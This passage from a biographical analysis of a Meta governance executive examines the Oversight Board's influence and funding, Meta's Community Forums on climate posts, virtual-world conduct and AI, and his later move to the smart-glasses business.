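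Turner does give a concrete example of success. After the Board's advice, Meta gave users more specific notices when it removed posts because a government had reported them as illegal. Notification rates rose by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram over a year. But in September 2026 the Board called Meta's rules for AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", according to the title of a news report by Bell (2026). The Board has influenced Meta's rules, but whether that influence lasts, as Harris hoped, depends on how often Meta chooses to agree with the Board.

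### The charge of ducking responsibility

Many people suspected that Facebook wanted someone else to blame. Engadget (2019) repeated TechCrunch's warning that the Board could help the company's leaders avoid responsibility for unpopular decisions. Klonick listed the same possibility among Facebook's motives, along with public relations and the hope of holding off regulators. Harris rejected the idea that Facebook was trying to avoid responsibility for its toughest decisions in Wired in January 2020.

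The small number of cases supports him, since a Board that hears dozens of disputes cannot relieve Facebook of many decisions. Zuckerberg also told Klonick that he saw no path to "ever getting out of the business" of making them. But under Harris's own tests, Facebook refers the most public and divisive disputes, which are the ones a company would like to hand over. Harris had also told Farrar that outsiders should have a say in such decisions. A single case may not show an outsider whether Facebook is sharing responsibility or avoiding it. Better evidence is whether Facebook also accepts criticism of its general policies, and its record on that is mixed.

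### Money, size and imitators

Facebook's first $130 million for the Board was meant to last six years, or two terms for the members. Critics noted that the company could let the Board close afterwards. Moore told reporters in 2020 that after two or three years Facebook would begin discussing an endowment, which would make the Board financially independent. Meta has since committed money through 2028, which Carozza, the Board's co-chair, called a "top-up" in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*. The Board has outlasted its original funding period, but the new money is not an endowment, so the members will again need Meta's goodwill if they want to continue after 2028.

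The Board has also never reached the 40 members Harris announced, and had 20 in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026). This affects its independence, because Clegg wrote in 2020 that Facebook would help to choose members until there were 40. If that arrangement still stands, the company has never stopped helping to choose them.

In 2019 Facebook hoped that other platforms would eventually use the Board too. Carozza acknowledges that other companies have "not yet embraced" this level of scrutiny. The Board has lately turned to AI developers, and on October 1, 2026 it published an open letter to them, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*. The Board has more practical experience of such oversight than almost anyone, and it also has an interest in finding new companies to oversee.

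## Vice President of Governance and the Community Forums, from 2021

Once the Oversight Board was running, Harris wanted Meta to involve ordinary users in its decisions, as it had involved prominent experts through the Board. By then he was vice president of governance. He took that post between July 2019, when Chatham House called him Director of Global Affairs, and August 2022, the date of the earliest biography with the new title.

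Concordia gives the fullest description of the job in a version of his biography dated March 10, 2023. Harris directed 50 people who worked on business, policy, and trust and safety (protecting users from abuse). In 2019 his core team had about a dozen people. His remit covered Facebook, Instagram and the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that Meta hoped people would enter through headsets. The biography also gives him a "leadership role" in how the whole industry would build the metaverse's architecture, but what he published on the subject concerns rules of behaviour in virtual worlds rather than their construction.

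In November 2022 Harris gave a podcast interview to Conor Gaughan. According to Gaughan's write-up, The Business Download's *Consensus In Conversation With Meta*, Harris got to know Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, while they were all working on a big issue facing California. Gaughan does not name the issue, but it may have been housing, since a later biography credits Harris with partnerships to build housing and infrastructure in the state. If Gaughan is right, Harris knew Zuckerberg before he joined Facebook, which would help to explain why the company gave an environmental consultant a project so close to Zuckerberg.

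### How a Community Forum works

A Community Forum is a structured discussion in which a representative group of ordinary people gives Meta non-binding views on a company question. Governments have used similar methods for decades, often calling them citizens' assemblies.

Meta chooses the question and hires an outside organisation to run the event. For the first forums it hired the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British consultancy that advises governments and companies on policy. The organisers recruit a group that resembles the wider user base in nationality, ethnicity, income and politics. Participants meet online, read briefing material, question experts and talk in small groups. At the end the organisers record the participants' views, and Meta decides what to do in response.

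BIT recorded opinion in two ways. In its first forums, participants tried to find common ground and then voted on a short list of options. For the later forum on the metaverse, it used Deliberative Polling, a Stanford method that surveys a representative sample of people before and after they study and discuss an issue. Participants in a deliberative poll do not have to agree. The result is the spread of opinion in the second survey and the change since the first. If support for a rule rose from 40 to 55 percent, for example, the 15 points would be an estimate of the effect of learning and discussion. Because opinions also change for other reasons, researchers can check that estimate against a similar group that answers both surveys without taking part in the deliberation.

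The forums cost far more than an ordinary survey. The justification is that most users have never thought about how a platform should rank a misleading post, so a survey would mostly collect first reactions. In a September 2022 post, the Behavioural Insights Team argued that deliberation produces more considered opinions and can reduce polarisation. It also expected users to have more respect for rules that people like them had helped to shape. A forum of a few hundred people cannot test that effect, because nearly all the users who must follow the rules will never have heard of the forum.

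### The climate pilots

Meta and BIT tried the method between February and April 2022 with three online assemblies, two in the United States and one international. Around 260 Facebook users from the United States, Nigeria, India, Brazil and France took part. They met for three days over two weekends.

The pilot panels considered what Meta should do about climate posts that may mislead people but contain no false claim that a fact-checker could debunk. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, wrote about the pilots in Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance* (2022), which The Verge also published. Meta declined to give him real examples of such posts, and he imagined a popular user asking in winter why it is cold outside if climate change is real. Expertise does not settle what to do about such a post, so the subject suited a lay panel. It was also sensitive for Meta, because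 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had reported that February that Facebook labelled only about half of the posts promoting articles from leading publishers of climate denial.

After briefings on Meta's policies, climate misinformation and freedom of expression, participants voted on four options:

- Meta should inform users, for example by adding a warning or an authoritative fact to the post.
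- Meta should reduce the spread of such posts, by ranking them lower or making them harder to share.
- Meta should prohibit them.
- Meta should do nothing.

All three assemblies preferred the first option. Participants generally opposed reducing the spread of posts because they thought this would also reduce discussion of climate change. The American participants disagreed strongly about which option was worst, with some most disliking doing nothing and others most disliking a ban. However, people across the political spectrum could accept labels and links. Some participants wanted Meta to be firmer with users who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate, without giving credible details.

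Harris told Newton that it was "really striking" how many people agreed. The agreement is less surprising given that two of the four options were extremes, and groups seeking consensus often settle on the mildest measure that still counts as action. Labels were also close to what Meta was already doing.

In a second post in October, the Behavioural Insights Team acknowledged a more serious weakness. The organisers had not told participants how well each option was likely to work, so people chose labels without knowing whether labels correct anyone's beliefs. Some participants also had trouble telling misleading posts from false ones, although the exercise depended on that distinction.

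BIT's two accounts of the result give nearly opposite impressions of what users wanted. In September it wrote that the assemblies wanted Meta to take action "to curb the spread of problematic climate content", but in October it reported that they mostly opposed the option of reducing the spread. The October account is more detailed and matches what Harris wrote, so it is probably the accurate one.

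The pilots were also too small to measure opinion in each country. If the three assemblies were similar in size, the international one had only about twenty people per country. The pilots did achieve their main purpose, which was to show that strangers could discuss a divisive subject politely online and reach a decision. In a survey afterwards, 80 percent of participants said that users like them should have a say in Facebook's policies. People who have just spent two weekends taking part are likely to favour the idea, and BIT found that their support depended on Meta acting on their recommendations.

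### Harris's case for the forums

Harris told Newton in September 2022 that Meta did not want to make "so many of these decisions" alone. He thought people were well placed to weigh hard trade-offs if the company set up the process properly. Newton was sympathetic, and had called that June for platforms to try more democracy, but he reported that Meta would not tell him what the assemblies had decided, that more executives and product teams needed to accept the idea, and that the process had to become cheaper. Newton also saw a political motive, because a federal appeals court had just let Texas enforce a law restricting content moderation, and platforms that the public distrusted were in a weak position to defend their right to moderate at all.

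That autumn, Harris made the argument at greater length in *Governing social media*, an op-ed in The Hill. He started from the premise he had used for the Oversight Board, that a few private companies have too much power over online speech. He wrote that lawmakers should make new rules and that companies should meanwhile share decision-making. The Board had brought in experts, and a forum would also give "regular people" a say. He cited the pilots as evidence that people with opposing views could agree on a difficult policy and that some would change their minds.

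For precedents he cited a constitutional amendment in Ireland, work on disasters and population pressure in Uganda, and "changing the election system in parts of Canada". The Canadian example is wrong. Citizens' assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario recommended new voting systems, but neither proposal passed its referendum. The Irish example is sound, but although Irish assemblies were advisory like Meta's forums, the government put some of their proposals to a binding national vote. After a Meta forum, the company's executives make the decision without a vote by Facebook users.

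Harris was also cautious in the op-ed about what Meta would do with the climate results. He expected them to make the company "more likely to invest" in informing people about its approach, without promising that it would adopt the policy users preferred.

Harris's last argument was that no single company would build or manage the metaverse, and that creators, developers, companies and users would share responsibility for governing it. By that reasoning, asking users about the rules early would be good practice for a virtual world that no one owned. Consulting people before a product's rules are settled makes sense, but the virtual world Meta asked them about was Horizon Worlds, its own social app, where Meta wrote and enforced the code of conduct.

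### The metaverse forum

In November 2022 Meta announced a much larger forum. Harris said in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums*, a post on the company's website, that nearly 6,000 people from 32 countries would take part the following month. More than 6,000 did. BIT ran the event in consultation with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and used Stanford's online platform for the discussions.

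The subject was conduct in closed virtual spaces, such as private rooms in Horizon Worlds. These are harder to moderate than a Facebook page because words and gestures leave nothing to review unless they are recorded, and recording them means watching people who thought they were in private. Participants could question experts on security, privacy and social media before giving their views.

The design corrected several faults of the pilots. An average of about 190 people per country is enough for a rough national estimate, since a simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The two surveys could show how opinions had changed, which a single vote at the end cannot. Outside advisers on content moderation, virtual reality and freedom of expression checked the briefing materials for neutrality, which matters because whoever writes the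 briefing can influence the result.

Harris also made firmer promises about the follow-up. Meta would publish the results, respond to them and explain any action it took, and BIT and Stanford would assess the process. The recommendations remained non-binding, and Meta had again picked the subject. The promise to respond is similar on paper to Meta's duty to answer the Oversight Board's policy recommendations, but the Board can return to a subject in its next case and complain if Meta has done nothing, while a forum's members disband when it ends.

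### Ovadya's criticism and the question of results

Aviv Ovadya, a technologist, had been recommending something like these forums before Meta made them public. He had published a paper on what he called "platform democracy", which Newton cited when he first discussed the idea. In a 2023 Wired article, excerpted by The Living Library, Ovadya recalled that Facebook consulted him and other experts about manipulated media in the spring of 2019, and that he then met several of the employees who later set up the forums.

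He wanted the experiment to succeed, but he argued that participants had too little power and that the process was not open enough. Both points fit the evidence from the pilots. Meta set the question, the participants voted on a fixed list, and the company was free to ignore the answer. Meta also withheld the outcome from Newton in September, months after the last assembly, although BIT published it in October.

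Giving participants more power would not be simple, because a company can hardly promise to carry out whatever a forum recommends before it knows whether the idea is legal or technically possible. But it could let participants help choose the question, or promise in advance to accept any choice from a narrow range of options. Meta can make the second kind of promise, at least for individual posts, as it has with the Oversight Board.

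There is little evidence that the forums changed a product. When BIT asked Meta what it had done with the climate results, the company listed work with climate communication researchers, continued support for its Climate Science Center, a web page about its policy and a new tool called Climate Info Finder, which let users search for reliable information and attach a link to a comment. All of these inform users, as the assemblies had wanted. But Meta described the lessons as "integrated" into ongoing efforts, so some of this work would presumably have happened anyway. Participants had also voted for attaching a warning or fact to misleading posts, and none of these measures quite does that. The pilots produced no case in which Meta changed its plans because of a forum, which would be clearer evidence of influence.

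### Two forums on AI

Harris had left his governance role by the time Meta held the first of its forums on artificial intelligence in October 2023. The Media Law Resource Center's *Online Content Moderation* (2023), the programme for a conference session on October 6 that year, describes him as vice president of Meta's "augmented reality family" and "previously" vice president of governance.

| Subject | When people met | Participants | Countries | Harris's connection |
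|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading climate posts | February to April 2022 | About 260 | 5 | Promoted the results |
| Conduct in virtual spaces | December 2022 | Over 6,000 | 32 | Announced it as head of governance |
| Generative AI | October 2023 | 1,545 | 4 | Had moved to another job |
| AI agents | October 2024 | 887 | 5 | Had moved to another job |

The third forum dealt with AI systems that produce text and images, and the fourth with systems that carry out tasks for users. Nick Clegg, Harris's former superior, and a colleague, Jennifer Broxmeyer, signed Meta's announcements about them. The same conference biography credits Harris with having "pioneered new ways to govern artificial intelligence". He may have helped to plan the first AI forum before he left, and both AI forums followed a model he had promoted. But the forums he publicly led were about climate posts and virtual worlds,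 so the claim about AI needs a stronger source than his own biography.

His connection with Community Alignment is even weaker. This later Meta programme collects people's preferences among AI answers so that developers can train models on a wider range of views. Like the forums, it consults ordinary people, but participants compare answers instead of discussing a policy with each other. Meta released the data in 2025, about two years after Harris changed jobs.

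### Smart glasses, since 2023

Harris now works on the commercial side of Meta's smart glasses. The latest dated source, Stanford SystemX's *Lessons from Meta Glasses* (2026), announces a talk he was to give at Stanford on April 30, 2026. According to its biography of him, he "leads Meta's wearables business" and took the job three years earlier. Since Concordia still listed him in governance on March 10, 2023, he probably moved that spring, and certainly before October.

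Harris was still discussing the Oversight Board in October 2023, when he spoke at a conference session on the Board and the future of content moderation. He appeared with Alison Stein, a lawyer at Jenner & Block who had worked with his team on founding the Board. He had recently been a visiting scholar at Stanford's business school.

Harris probably runs only part of the wearables business. His biography says he leads the business, but it also says he directs "go-to-market", meaning how a company prices, promotes and sells a product. His part covers the Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses, Meta's glasses with a built-in display, and its wrist devices. In June 2025, when Meta launched Oakley glasses that take pictures and answer questions with AI, Fortune (2025) interviewed a different executive, Alex Himel, as the vice president in charge of wearables. The biography and the interview may instead describe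 different periods.

According to his Stanford SystemX biography, Meta has sold millions of these devices since Harris took the job, and sales have grown more than forty-fold. The biography gives no starting figure, so the growth rate may partly reflect low initial sales. The people who designed the glasses also contributed to the growth. Still, these results are much easier to measure than those of his governance work, where even a successful forum might not visibly change a product.

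The same biography calls his earlier post "vice president for global affairs", reporting to Clegg. It mentions high-stakes policy decisions and government negotiations without naming any. Harris signed his own 2022 articles as vice president of governance, so the title in the biography is probably a broader name for the same job. He has also joined the advisory board of Hiro Capital, a venture firm that invests in AI, spatial computing, defence and space, and he is co-chair of Joint Venture Silicon Valley.

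Clegg left Meta in 2025. Joel Kaplan, who joined the company in 2011 after serving in George W. Bush's White House, is now its chief global affairs officer, according to Meta's profile *Joel Kaplan*. Louise Turner signed Meta's March 2026 report on its dealings with the Oversight Board. Harris had left governance well before either change, so neither can explain his move.
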